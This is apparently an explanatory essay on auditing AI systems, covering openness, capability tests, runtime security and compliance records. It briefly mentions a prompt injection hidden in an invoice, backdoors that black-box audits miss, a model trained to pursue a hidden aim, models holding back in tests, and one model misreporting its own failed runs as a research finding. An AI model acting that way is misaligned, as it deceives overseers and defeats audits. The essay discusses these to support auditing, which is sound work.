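# Auditing AI systems: can openness, capability, runtime security and compliance be assessed separately?

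## What an AI audit examines, and what "separately" can mean

An AI audit is a systematic examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, in which a qualified party gathers evidence and checks it against a claim or a standard. The practice descends from financial and workplace safety auditing, but the research field is young. *Auditing large language models* (2023) traces it to *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues. New York City now requires an independent audit of companies that use AI in employment decisions, and the European Union's AI Act provides for a conformity assessment, in some cases by an outside body, before a high-risk system goes on the market.

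The largest developers followed in December 2026, when Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month.

An AI audit may examine what outsiders can inspect (openness), what the system can do (capability), whether it resists attack and stays within its permissions while running (runtime security), and whether records show that people and machines kept the rules (compliance evidence). These questions call for different skills, but assigning each to a different specialist and combining the reports works only if a finding on one property can be valid without findings on the others. Whether that is so depends partly on evidence and partly on what "separately" means.

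### Audit, assessment, evaluation, verification

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the developers of the most capable AI systems, distinguishes between assessment, evaluation, verification and audit, terms that people often use interchangeably. Assessment is the broadest term and means any effort, rigorous or informal, to determine the properties of an AI system or company. Evaluation means measuring, characterising or analysing those properties. Verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a stated figure for the computing power used in training. An audit is a stricter kind of assessment, in which a qualified party systematically examines evidence about an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Its purpose is to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation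 meets the applicable standards. A test score alone is therefore an evaluation, not an audit. Assurance levels grade audits by how much the auditor checked itself and how much it took on trust.

If a company claims only that it thought about safety before releasing a product, an auditor can verify the claim and learn almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should also measure companies against outside standards, including informal best practice. *Auditing large language models* makes a related distinction between compliance audits, which check something against rules fixed in advance, and risk audits, which are open-ended investigations of how it works and what could go wrong. The paper argued in 2023 that compliance audits alone were unlikely to give enough assurance about language models, because standards had yet to emerge and because one model has so many different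 uses. The first reason has weakened now that California, New York and the EU have all written rules for frontier developers, but the second has not.

Three more terms concern what an audit needs to succeed. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions and carries them out with tools such as a mailbox or a database. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on a person's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. Someone then has to find out what happened, whether it broke a policy, and who or what was responsible.

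Accountability is the goal of being able to answer those questions. A system is auditable if it produces, keeps and exposes enough trustworthy evidence to answer them. Auditing is the work of reconstructing events from that evidence and judging them. A careful auditor can still fail to reconstruct what happened if, for example, the agent never recorded which customer files it opened.

Auditability is also different from being open to view. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes it from transparency, the availability of information about a system, and from explainability, people's ability to follow how the system reaches a decision. Verma and colleagues consider both helpful to an audit, but their definition allows a system to be auditable without being inherently transparent or explainable. Similarly, a bank can let an inspector read its vault records without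 making them public.

### A model, a system, an organisation

Suppose a manufacturing company runs an AI purchasing agent. The agent reads emailed invoices, looks up each supplier in the company's register, writes to suppliers when an amount or order number does not match, and pays invoices of up to 5,000 euros. It passes larger invoices to a member of staff. The company pays a developer to use the language model at the agent's core and did not train the model itself.

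An auditor could examine the model, the system or the organisation. The model is the trained network, which only takes in and puts out text. The system is the model plus everything the company has put around it: its standing instructions, the supplier register, the mailbox, the payment interface and the check that stops payments above 5,000 euros. The organisation is the company, including its rules about who may raise that limit, who reads the alerts, and who decides what to do when the developer replaces the model.

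*Auditing large language models* uses much the same division. It proposes governance audits of the companies that provide models, model audits of the models, and application audits of the products that other firms build on them, though an audit may also examine a process or a combination of these. It treats the levels as strongly interconnected. For example, continuous monitoring of an application presupposes that the provider has a monitoring plan, which only a governance audit can confirm. The purchasing agent also involves a second organisation, the developer. Brundage and colleagues hold that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if someone had also audited the frontier model or system it builds on.

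*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) cites a count by Rismani and colleagues in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI target the model and only 3% target the full system. The paper's own review narrowed 4,259 documents to 58 that treat the joining of parts as something to audit, and nearly two-thirds of those propose an approach instead of applying an existing one. As a warning, the paper describes the two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Updated control software had gone into service without adequate review, and the pilots lacked training in countering the errors that followed. Testing the software alone or examining the pilots alone would not obviously have revealed how badly the two fitted together.

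An auditor has to draw a system boundary, which sets which model, tools, filters, people and machines count as part of the audited system. Davis and colleagues identify six kinds of element to consider: data or input, the model, its output, the interaction with users, the deployment setting and the wider ecosystem. The choice of boundary can reverse a result. For example, a cleverly worded invoice might cause the model to order a payment of 50,000 euros, which the payment check then blocks. An auditor who leaves the check outside the boundary would correctly report that the agent attempts payments far above its limit, while an auditor who includes the check would also be correct in reporting that the agent cannot make them.

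Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" to treat a partial unit of analysis as enough to judge the whole. They favour taking the company as the main unit and stating every component finding in relation to it. Following that rule in full is demanding for a firm with one purchasing agent, but an audit report can easily state which unit the audit examined.

### The four properties

Openness describes which parts of a system (its weights, training data, code and documentation) the public can obtain, and on what terms. Auditor access is different because it covers whatever an auditor may inspect or query, whether or not it is public. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) treats auditor access as one of three resources that affect whether an audit succeeds, along with test data and computing power.

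Capability measurement estimates what a system can do, usually from its performance on set tasks. The estimate depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into prompts, tools or further training to bring out the system's full ability.

Runtime security means that a running system resists attack and stays within its permissions. A tester might hide an instruction in an invoice and see whether the purchasing agent obeys it.

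Compliance evidence is the records, logs, documents and test results that someone offers to show that a company followed a rule. The auditor has to judge whether this evidence is good enough to decide the matter, which is different from judging whether the company behaved well.

An AI audit need not be divided into these four areas. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) uses six categories from a report by the US standards agency NIST: how well the system functions, its operation and infrastructure, its interaction with people, safety and security, compliance, and large-scale impact. The paper adds that the categories interact, since a misunderstanding between a person and a system can cause a safety failure.

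*Towards Auditable AI Systems*, a German white paper by Berghoff, Böddinghaus and colleagues (2022), set out a matrix for scoring seven technical aspects of an AI system, including security, performance and traceability, in each phase of the system's life. Each cell was to hold a score from 0 (not auditable) to 10 (fully auditable). Traceability, risk management and, in part, performance scored best because auditors could borrow methods from older fields. Security, safety, robustness and interpretability scored lower. The scores deserve little weight because Berghoff and colleagues estimated them from experience and intuition. It matters more that, as they acknowledge, many of the aspects partly overlap and could be grouped in other ways, so scores in separate cells can look like separate findings even when they aren't.

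### Two meanings of "independent"

Most definitions of an audit use the word "independent" to describe the auditor. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), the international standard, lists independence and an evidence-based approach among the principles of auditing. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, part of a review of US Space Shuttle software, is older but remains one of the clearest texts on what independence involves. It divides independence into technical, managerial and financial. Technical independence requires reviewers who took no part in the development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. Managerial independence means that a separate organisation decides what to examine, how and when. Financial independence means that the developer does not control the reviewers' budget.

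A reviewer can be independent in some ways but not others. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center was managerially independent of the Shuttle programme because it reported to the centre's director, but the programme provided part of its funding. Independence can also cause delays. The US Air Force told the National Academies' committee that the farther reviewers were from the daily work, the longer their findings took to reach the developers.

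The same concerns have returned in AI. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that AI companies neither own nor govern the organisations that evaluate them, have no other significant business with them, and pay them nothing that hangs on the findings. Evaluators should also keep full editorial control. (The word "embedded" has shifted between the two texts. For the National Academies it meant reviewers inside the developer's own team, whom they considered barely independent at all. For the Forum it means outside organisations that work within the company.)

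Assessing a property separately means reaching a sound finding on it without first having findings on the others. This differs from auditor independence, which is freedom from the control, money and technical components of the party under audit. Procedurally, ISO's guidelines allow auditors to apply a range of criteria "separately or in combination", so an auditor may examine the payment rules one month and the privacy rules the next. Whether the first finding is sound without the second depends on the properties being assessed.

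Neither kind of independence guarantees the other. An auditor with no ties to the manufacturing company can still base a finding about payments on a log whose security nobody has checked. The company's own staff, who have no auditor independence, can measure how accurately the agent reads invoices without knowing anything about the log. Shared tools can weaken both kinds of independence. The National Academies warn that tools reviewers share with developers may mask errors, and they ask for extra tests of any such tool. An auditor who observes the agent through the company's own monitoring software gives up some auditor independence and makes the finding depend on whether that software works.

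### When one property can fail without the other

The test of separate failure is a simple way to check whether two properties are separate. They pass if each could fall short in some system while the other holds. A car's brakes and speedometer pass, since either can break while the other works. "Can drive at 100 km/h" and "can move" do not, because every car that can drive at 100 km/h can also move. "Falls short" means only that a property is below the level the audit requires, so a closed model is not faulty just because it falls short on openness.

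Openness, capability, runtime security and compliance evidence all pass, and four versions of the purchasing agent are enough to show it:

- The developer publishes nothing about the model, yet the agent reads invoices accurately, resists attack and keeps complete records.
- The model is fully public, the agent is secure and its records are complete, but it misreads one invoice in five.
- The agent is open, able and well documented, and it obeys a line of white text on an invoice that tells it to email the supplier list to a stranger. The log faithfully records the email.
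- The agent is open, able and secure, and its records never show who approved a payment.

Each of the four versions falls short on a different property while the other three hold. Together they show that any one of the four properties can fail while any other holds, which covers all twelve ordered pairs.

That result shows less than it seems to, because the test requires only that two combinations be possible, and almost any two properties with different names will pass. Nian and colleagues, for example, set out five conditions for auditing an agent and argue that each can fail while the others hold. They also write that the five "are not independent", because nobody can trust the record on any other condition if someone could have altered it unnoticed. Both statements are true, since conditions that can fail separately may still rely on the same record as evidence. At least five kinds of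 dependence can remain between properties that pass the test.

| Kind of dependence | Definition | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Correlated scores | Across a stated group of systems, knowing the score on A improves a prediction of the score on B. | In a neglected fleet, vans with bad speedometers more often have bad brakes. |
| Causal effect | An intervention that changes A also changes B. | New tyres shorten a car's stopping distance. |
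| Dependence of evidence | The finding on A is credible only if B holds. | A brake test from 50 km/h misleads if the speedometer is wrong. |
| Shared definition | The findings on A and B use the same term, and giving it another meaning can change both. | Braking distance and fuel use "fully loaded" both wait on what a full load weighs. |
| Conditional requirement | A rule uses the level of A to set how much of B a system must have. | A faster car must have stronger brakes. |

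Two properties can pass the test and still be correlated. In an invented fleet of 100 vans, 60 have good brakes and a good speedometer, 20 have neither, 10 have only good brakes and 10 have only a good speedometer. Each part fails without the other in 10 vans, so the pair passes. Yet 60 of the 70 vans with a good speedometer have good brakes (86%), compared with 10 of the 30 with a bad one (33%). If A is a good speedometer and B is good brakes, P(B | A) is 86% while P(B) is 70%. A mechanic can still assess the two separately, because testing the brakes doesn't require looking at the dashboard. The danger is that the mechanic will see a good speedometer and skip the brakes, which would let through 10 vans with bad brakes.

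Correlation does not imply a causal effect either. Bad maintenance may cause both faults in the fleet, and replacing a speedometer would not fix the brakes. Tyres, however, do affect stopping distance. They still pass the test of separate failure, because a car with new tyres and worn brake pads can stop too late, while one with worn tyres and excellent brakes may stop in time on a dry road. Suppose the manufacturing company lets its purchasing agent open web links in invoices to find missing order numbers. The agent becomes more capable, but attackers also gain a new place to leave instructions for it. Auditors could have measured capability and security separately before the change and reached sound findings, but they would need to check both again before applying those findings to the changed agent.

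Dependence of evidence directly undermines separate assessment, because a fault in one part can falsify the finding about another. If a speedometer shows 50 km/h during a brake test when the car is doing 40, the car stops in 64% of the distance it would need from 50, since braking distance grows with the square of speed. Brakes that need 50% more distance than they should would then appear to stop in 96% of the proper distance and pass, even though the speedometer has no effect on the brakes themselves.

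In terms of probability, evidence E supports a conclusion A when E is more likely if A is true than if A is false, or P(E | A) > P(E | not A). The finding on A depends on B if this inequality holds when B is true but not when B is false. For example, let E be a log that shows no payment above 5,000 euros, A the claim that the agent made no such payment, and B the claim that nobody can tamper with the log. If B is true, a clean log is very likely if the agent kept to the limit and very unlikely if it did not. If an intruder can delete entries at will, a clean log is to be expected either way, so it does not support A.

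A shared definition creates a weaker tie between assessments, since auditors have to agree on a meaning beforehand but need not know each other's results. The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, shows how much a definition can change a finding. As Vadlamani and colleagues recount, the news organisation ProPublica found racial disparities in the tool's false positive rates and inferred discrimination against Black defendants. The developer replied that the tool was fair in another sense, calibration across groups. Both sides used the same underlying data. For the purchasing agent, the difficult term to define is "the system". If the definition excludes the payment check, the security finding gets worse, and auditors have to assess compliance without the check's records.

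Under a conditional requirement, the security a system needs depends on its capability, so auditors can measure the two separately but need both results to decide whether the system passes. If a is the level of capability, b is the security score, and r(a) is the security that the rule requires at that level, the system passes when b is at least r(a). Suppose the company's policy sets harder attack tests for any agent that can complete a purchase unaided. Security testers can measure b without knowing what the agent can do, but they can't say whether b is high enough until someone has measured a. A more capable model can therefore turn a pass into a fail even if the security score doesn't change.

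## Openness: what the public can see and what an auditor needs to see

Openness is the easiest of the four properties to assess on its own, because an assessor can list what a developer has published and read the terms without running the model. But a developer can publish a model's weights and withhold most of what an auditor would want to know about it, so the word "open" can mislead people into thinking that anyone can check the system.

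### The parts of a release

A developer can publish or withhold a model's weights, training data, code and documentation. The licence sets out what people may do with them. The weights are numbers set during training, and anyone who has them and a powerful enough computer can run the model and change it. The code includes the programs used to clean the data, train the model and run it. The documentation covers test results, known faults and intended uses.

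Models are often open in some of these respects but not others. In the summer of 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI published the weights of its model Kimi K3, but under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Size is another obstacle. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each, so the manufacturing company with the purchasing agent could download the model and still have no machine able to run it.

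### Grading openness

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the long-standing definition of open source software, has a pass-or-fail definition of open source AI. Anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it and to share it. To make those freedoms usable, the developer must supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information".

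Data information is a description of the training data. It must state where all the data came from, how the developer selected, labelled and filtered it, and where to get any that is public or for sale. It must also be detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer doesn't have to release the data itself, so a hospital's patient records can stay private. An auditor can then read how a filter was meant to work but can't search the data to check whether it did.

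Weights alone do not meet the definition. Even the term "Open Source weights" applies only to weights released with the data information and code used to derive them.

The Model Openness Framework, which White and colleagues published in 2024, has three classes. The lowest, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final weights and basic documentation under open licences. Open Tooling adds the code for training, testing and running the model. Open Science adds checkpoints saved during training, the code that processed the training data, and the data itself, which the Open Source Initiative does not require. Each class includes everything in the one below, so excellent documentation cannot make up for missing code.

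Both schemes grade a release. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) grades companies on what they disclose about their main model. It has 100 yes-or-no indicators: 34 on the resources that went into the model, 30 on the model and its release, and 36 on its use and effects. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. Seven of these submitted reports on their own practices, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six. AI agents helped them search, and people reviewed what the agents found. Companies could then clarify their practices and improve their disclosures.

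The average transparency score was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that xAI and Midjourney disclose nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or their steps to reduce those risks.

The average in 2024 was 58, but the two figures are hard to compare because the 2025 edition changed many indicators and added companies. Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power and energy used for its model in 2024 and no longer does. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably better, so the scores also partly reflect effort.

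Only one of the 100 indicators covers whether the weights are public, so publishing them can directly add at most one point. Developers of open models scored above average as a group, but IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open developers, averaged 30. Public weights are therefore a poor guide to whether a company discloses anything else. A high score is not evidence of good conduct either, because most points reward disclosure. A company that openly described weak safeguards could outscore one with strong safeguards that it did not disclose.

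### Public weights and private access

Moonshot has made the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, public, so anyone with the hardware can run the model as often as they like without Moonshot watching, examine its internal activity and retrain it. But the launch announcement gave no details of the training data, according to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. An auditor who has only the weights cannot establish whether Moonshot obtained the data lawfully or search the data for test questions, which would inflate the model's scores. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its tests.

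Suppose the developer behind the purchasing agent publishes nothing but lets an auditor use the weights, search the training data, read internal test results and question staff. The model would score close to zero on any scale of openness, but the auditor could investigate things that nobody outside Moonshot can investigate for Kimi.

If one laboratory publishes a doubtful result about Kimi, another can download the same model and rerun the test. Nobody outside the closed developer can repeat its auditor's work, so readers have to rely much more heavily on the auditor's independence.

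### How much access an audit needs

Most outside testers can only send a model questions and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this is too little. They distinguished four kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it lets the auditor test |
|---|---|---|
| Query-only ("black-box") | Inputs and outputs | Whether chosen inputs bring out a failure |
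| Partial ("grey-box") | Some internal values, such as the probabilities of words the model did not choose | How close the model came to a different answer |
| Full model ("white-box") | Weights, internal activity and the ability to retrain | Which inputs would push the model towards failure, what inside it produces a behaviour, and what it can do after retraining |
| Surrounding material ("outside-the-box") | Training data, code, documentation and internal test results | How a fault arose, and what the developer knew about it |

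Their case rests partly on the number of possible inputs. If a model misbehaves on a fraction p of inputs, an auditor who tries n random inputs will miss the fault with probability (1 − p)^n. With a fault on one input in a thousand, 3,000 queries miss it only about 5% of the time. But if someone has planted a fault in the purchasing agent's model that is triggered by a phrase on one invoice in a billion, a million random queries would miss it 99.9% of the time. An auditor with the weights can calculate which changes to an input make a bad output more likely, and use them to search for the fault. This search can also fail, but it depends less on luck.

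Query-only testing also makes it hard to tell the parts of a system apart. If a hosted model refuses to write attack code, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter in front of it. The difference matters little to ordinary users of the service, but a great deal if the developer plans to publish the weights, because the filter won't be part of the release.

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested how access affects an audit. They trained a model to secretly pursue the aim of pleasing the automated grader from its training, even where the grader was wrong, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth team could only query the model and didn't discover it. Four teams is a small sample, and because the successful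 teams had both weights and data, we can't tell from the exercise which helped more. The result does support the broader claim that auditors with query-only access can miss a fault that other auditors find.

Auditors can establish some findings with queries alone, however, without seeing the model's weights. If a tester gets the purchasing agent to email its supplier list to a stranger, that email proves that the agent can leak the list. Proving that it will not leak the list is much harder. The access an auditor needs therefore depends on the claim, and Brundage and colleagues want it to be proportional to the audit's scope and the level of assurance sought.

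### The case for confidentiality

Developers have good reasons not to publish everything. Explaining exactly how a filter recognises attack requests would help attackers evade it, and training methods are trade secrets. Brundage and colleagues accept that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential, and add that outsiders often need expert help to interpret what companies do publish.

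Public disclosure may not produce trust. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, treats disclosure as valuable mainly when it feeds into accountability. It cites Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford's list of ten limits of transparency, which include that disclosure can hide things on purpose and can favour seeing over understanding. One company told the agency that disclosure rules without consequences can be a "decoy". A developer could, for instance, release thousands of pages of test results in which the one worrying result is almost impossible to find.

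These objections to publication do not rule out giving auditors access. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Where even that is too risky, an AI system could summarise the material for them. The auditor's finding would then also depend on the quality of the summary.

Developers usually grant private access through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. They can also substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes, so an auditor could see everything and still be unable to report it. Auditors can guard against this without revealing trade secrets by stating in their reports what they inspected, which requests the developer refused and who could veto publication.

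Access also cannot make up for records that nobody kept. Verma and colleagues describe developers who see documenting their data as time-consuming and optional.

### What changes when the weights are public

Publishing a model's weights does not change what the model can do, but it does change who controls how the model is used. The operator of a hosted service can filter requests, watch for misuse, close accounts and update its safeguards. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) explains that a developer loses much of that control once copies of the weights circulate widely. Users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the model. Any protection that has to survive publication must therefore come from limits on what the model itself is able to do.

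Moonshot tried to provide some protection of this kind. It launched Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted service on 23 October 2026, with the weights to follow by 4 November. It said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

According to Maier, Moonshot had noticed that the model became better at exploiting software flaws as its later training grew. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, a stage in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It removed both and kept the general coding tasks. It then tested the resulting model on recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, a short hint and the compiled program, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the model's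 choosing.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the released model solved 81.0% of the tasks, while a version Moonshot trained without the cuts solved 90.5%. K3 had solved 33.3%, and DeepSeek's rival open model, V4.1-Flash, solved 85.7%.

The two versions of K3.1 Pro were similar apart from the cuts, so comparing them is close to an experiment and gives good evidence that removing the data lowered the score. The share of unsolved tasks doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. But the effect is modest compared with the improvement since K3. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points, and the cuts reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. One likely reason the effect wasn't larger is that finding and exploiting a flaw relies heavily on ordinary programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept.

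Openness affected capability here because Moonshot expected to lose control of the model and so chose to reduce its dangerous abilities in training. A closed developer could do the same, and another open developer could choose not to, so an auditor can't infer from public weights that a developer has reduced a model's dangerous abilities.

Britain's AI Security Institute later compared the model with Claude Mythos 5, a closed system that Anthropic had released in June, by testing both on simulated corporate networks with no human defenders (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) reports that on one small network Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. A difference of one attempt is too small to rank the two models. Kimi also completed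 a harder version of that network once, which Mythos 5 did not manage. Neither got through the institute's most difficult network, although two newer OpenAI models had.

On this evidence, Moonshot kept its promise, since its model did not extend the frontier. But the promise concerned how Kimi compared with other models and did not limit what Kimi could do. A model can be less capable than the leading ones and still be very good at breaking into networks.

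Whoever downloads the model can also try to put the missing skills back. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this on much smaller models, trained from scratch without material on biological threats. These models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such material, far more than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. However, the models trained without the material could still use the information when someone supplied it in a prompt. Moonshot made its cuts in later stages of training, on top of an existing model, so the protection in K3.1 Pro may be easier to undo.

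Public weights can also improve security. Moonshot argues, according to AsiaOne, that open models help more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Whether this outweighs the help to attackers depends on how quickly defenders and attackers act, which neither an openness grade nor a hacking score measures.

### From the hosted version to a downloaded copy

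Faisal (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that the institute ran Kimi through an API, the interface programs use to send requests to a hosted model, while Mythos 5 had its safeguards disabled. An auditor who relies on such a test has to ask how much of the result applies to a copy on someone else's computer.

If the hosted model can break into a test network, a copy with the same weights, tools and computing power should be able to do it too. But a copy may not refuse the tasks that the hosted model refuses, because the refusals may come from a filter that the copy lacks or from training that its owner can reverse. Kimi refused none of the institute's tasks, so this problem hardly arose in its case. In general, a score from the hosted version is a lower bound on what someone can get out of the published weights, and the owner of a copy may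 exceed it by retraining the model or giving it better tools.

Even the lower bound depends on the service running the published weights, and detecting a swapped model behind an interface is a problem for capability measurement. Many operators also round the weights to save memory (quantization), and a heavily rounded copy may perform worse than the version the auditor tested. The audit report should therefore identify the exact file and the precision at which it ran.

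Security findings carry over much less well from one deployment to another. Suppose the manufacturing company replaces its hosted model with a downloaded copy of the same one. Its invoices no longer leave the building, which removes one way for them to leak. But the company loses the provider's filter against hidden instructions, automatic updates and logs of each request, and now has to supply all of these itself. The developer may also have fewer legal obligations, since some rules exempt open models. An auditor would have to redraw the system boundary and repeat the attack tests, even though the model's accuracy in reading invoices might not have changed.

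The timing of findings about dangerous abilities matters more for a model with open weights than for a hosted one, whose operator can still add a safeguard after a bad result. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint British and American evaluation of K3, which Moonshot had launched on 16 July with the weights due by 27 July. K3 completed a 32-step attack on a deliberately vulnerable network in one of ten attempts, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, and Moonshot released the weights afterwards. The weights for K3.1 Pro were due within 12 days of its launch. The AI Security Institute published its results for that model on 8 December, more than a month after the deadline and too late for any finding to keep the weights private.

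## Capability measurement: what a test score supports

Findings about what a model can do, including the hacking results for Kimi, mostly come from scores on set tasks. A score measures how well one version of a model did on certain tasks under certain conditions. People usually want to draw a wider conclusion, such as that the model can't break into a company's network, but that requires several assumptions that the score doesn't establish.

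### From tasks to a claim

Suppose the manufacturing company tests its purchasing agent on 200 old invoices and the agent reads 190 of them correctly, a score of 95%. If the 200 are a random sample, the agent's accuracy on similar invoices probably lies between about 91% and 97%. A larger sample would narrow that range. But the claim that the agent can read the company's invoices also needs four assumptions that a larger sample wouldn't test:

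- The tasks represent the ability. A score on typed invoices in English may not hold for handwritten ones in Portuguese. (This is the problem of construct validity, whether a test measures what people say it measures.)
- Elicitation was sufficient. With clearer instructions or sharper scans, the agent might have read 198.
- The model tried. A model that holds back during a test scores below its ability.
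- The tested version is the deployed one. The developer may have changed the model since the test.

In a capability test, a success proves more than a failure. If an agent misreads a blurred invoice, the testers may have given it poor instructions, so its score is closer to a lower bound on its ability than to an estimate of it. This matters little to a company showing that its agent can do a job, but a great deal to a developer trying to show that a model can't do something dangerous.

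### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, expresses ability as a length of task. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes half the time. Researchers time people on a set of mostly software tasks, run the model on the same tasks, and fit a curve to show how its success rate falls as the tasks get longer. In simplified form:

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ H − log₂ t))

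Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the horizon and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as t increases. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t equals H, the bracket is zero and the probability of success is 50%.

A model with a 27-hour horizon can still be unreliable on shorter tasks. If β were 0.7, for example, it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 7 hours, and 95% of the time only on tasks of about an hour and a half. The horizon also doesn't mean that the model works for 27 hours.

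*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour, and horizons now double about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

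This progress makes measurement harder, partly because testers run out of difficult tasks. METR (2026) noted in a progress report for February that the original tasks mostly took people eight hours or less. Once a model completes nearly all of them, there are too few failures to show the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gave METR's estimate of this length for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

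Adding longer tasks creates another difficulty, because researchers often have to guess how long a person would take instead of timing someone. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertain human times. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. A systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning 27 hours into 12 or 62. The trend is therefore much more reliable than any single horizon, but an auditor applying a rule that starts at, say, 24 hours has to rely on a single horizon.

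The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of how hard it is for an AI system. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Among tasks that took people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones were hardly any harder for the AI systems. Raising a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

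Programs can't check the results of some kinds of work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A 27-hour horizon on checkable tasks can't be assumed to apply to such work.

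### When two models tie on an index

The research group Epoch AI has compared benchmark scores with performance at work. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Separately, its staff give models tasks from their own jobs, such as designing graphics and planning research, and grade the output against the standard they expect of an employee.

In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 performed similarly on both the index and the work tasks. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports index scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) found that both models met 65% of the work tasks' requirements on average.

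In November, the successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, roughly tied on the index again, but *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports scores of 65% for Astra and 82% for Fable on the work tasks. Anyone choosing between them on the index alone would have missed this 17-point gap.

One explanation is that a combined score can hide different strengths. In Lee's breakdown of the earlier pair, Astra scored a record 170 for mathematics but only 164 for software engineering, where Fable scored 167. Any single measure, including perplexity (how well a model predicts text), has this weakness. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks also favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them.

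A score of 65% on the work tasks doesn't mean that a model can do 65% of the job. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of its runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was studying. An employer would have to reject that report even if most of it were sound.

None of the six models in the November study met the employee standard on any task. But Epoch had already removed a chart-making task that Fable 5.1 could usually do acceptably in one try. If researchers drop tasks once models master them, the remaining tasks will always make models look incapable. The study also covers only one employer's work, so the manufacturing company would learn more from testing both models on its own invoices.

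### The ceiling and the floor

The ceiling of a model's ability is what it can do at its best, and the floor is what it does every time. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, it succeeds at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k, and on all k attempts with probability p^k.

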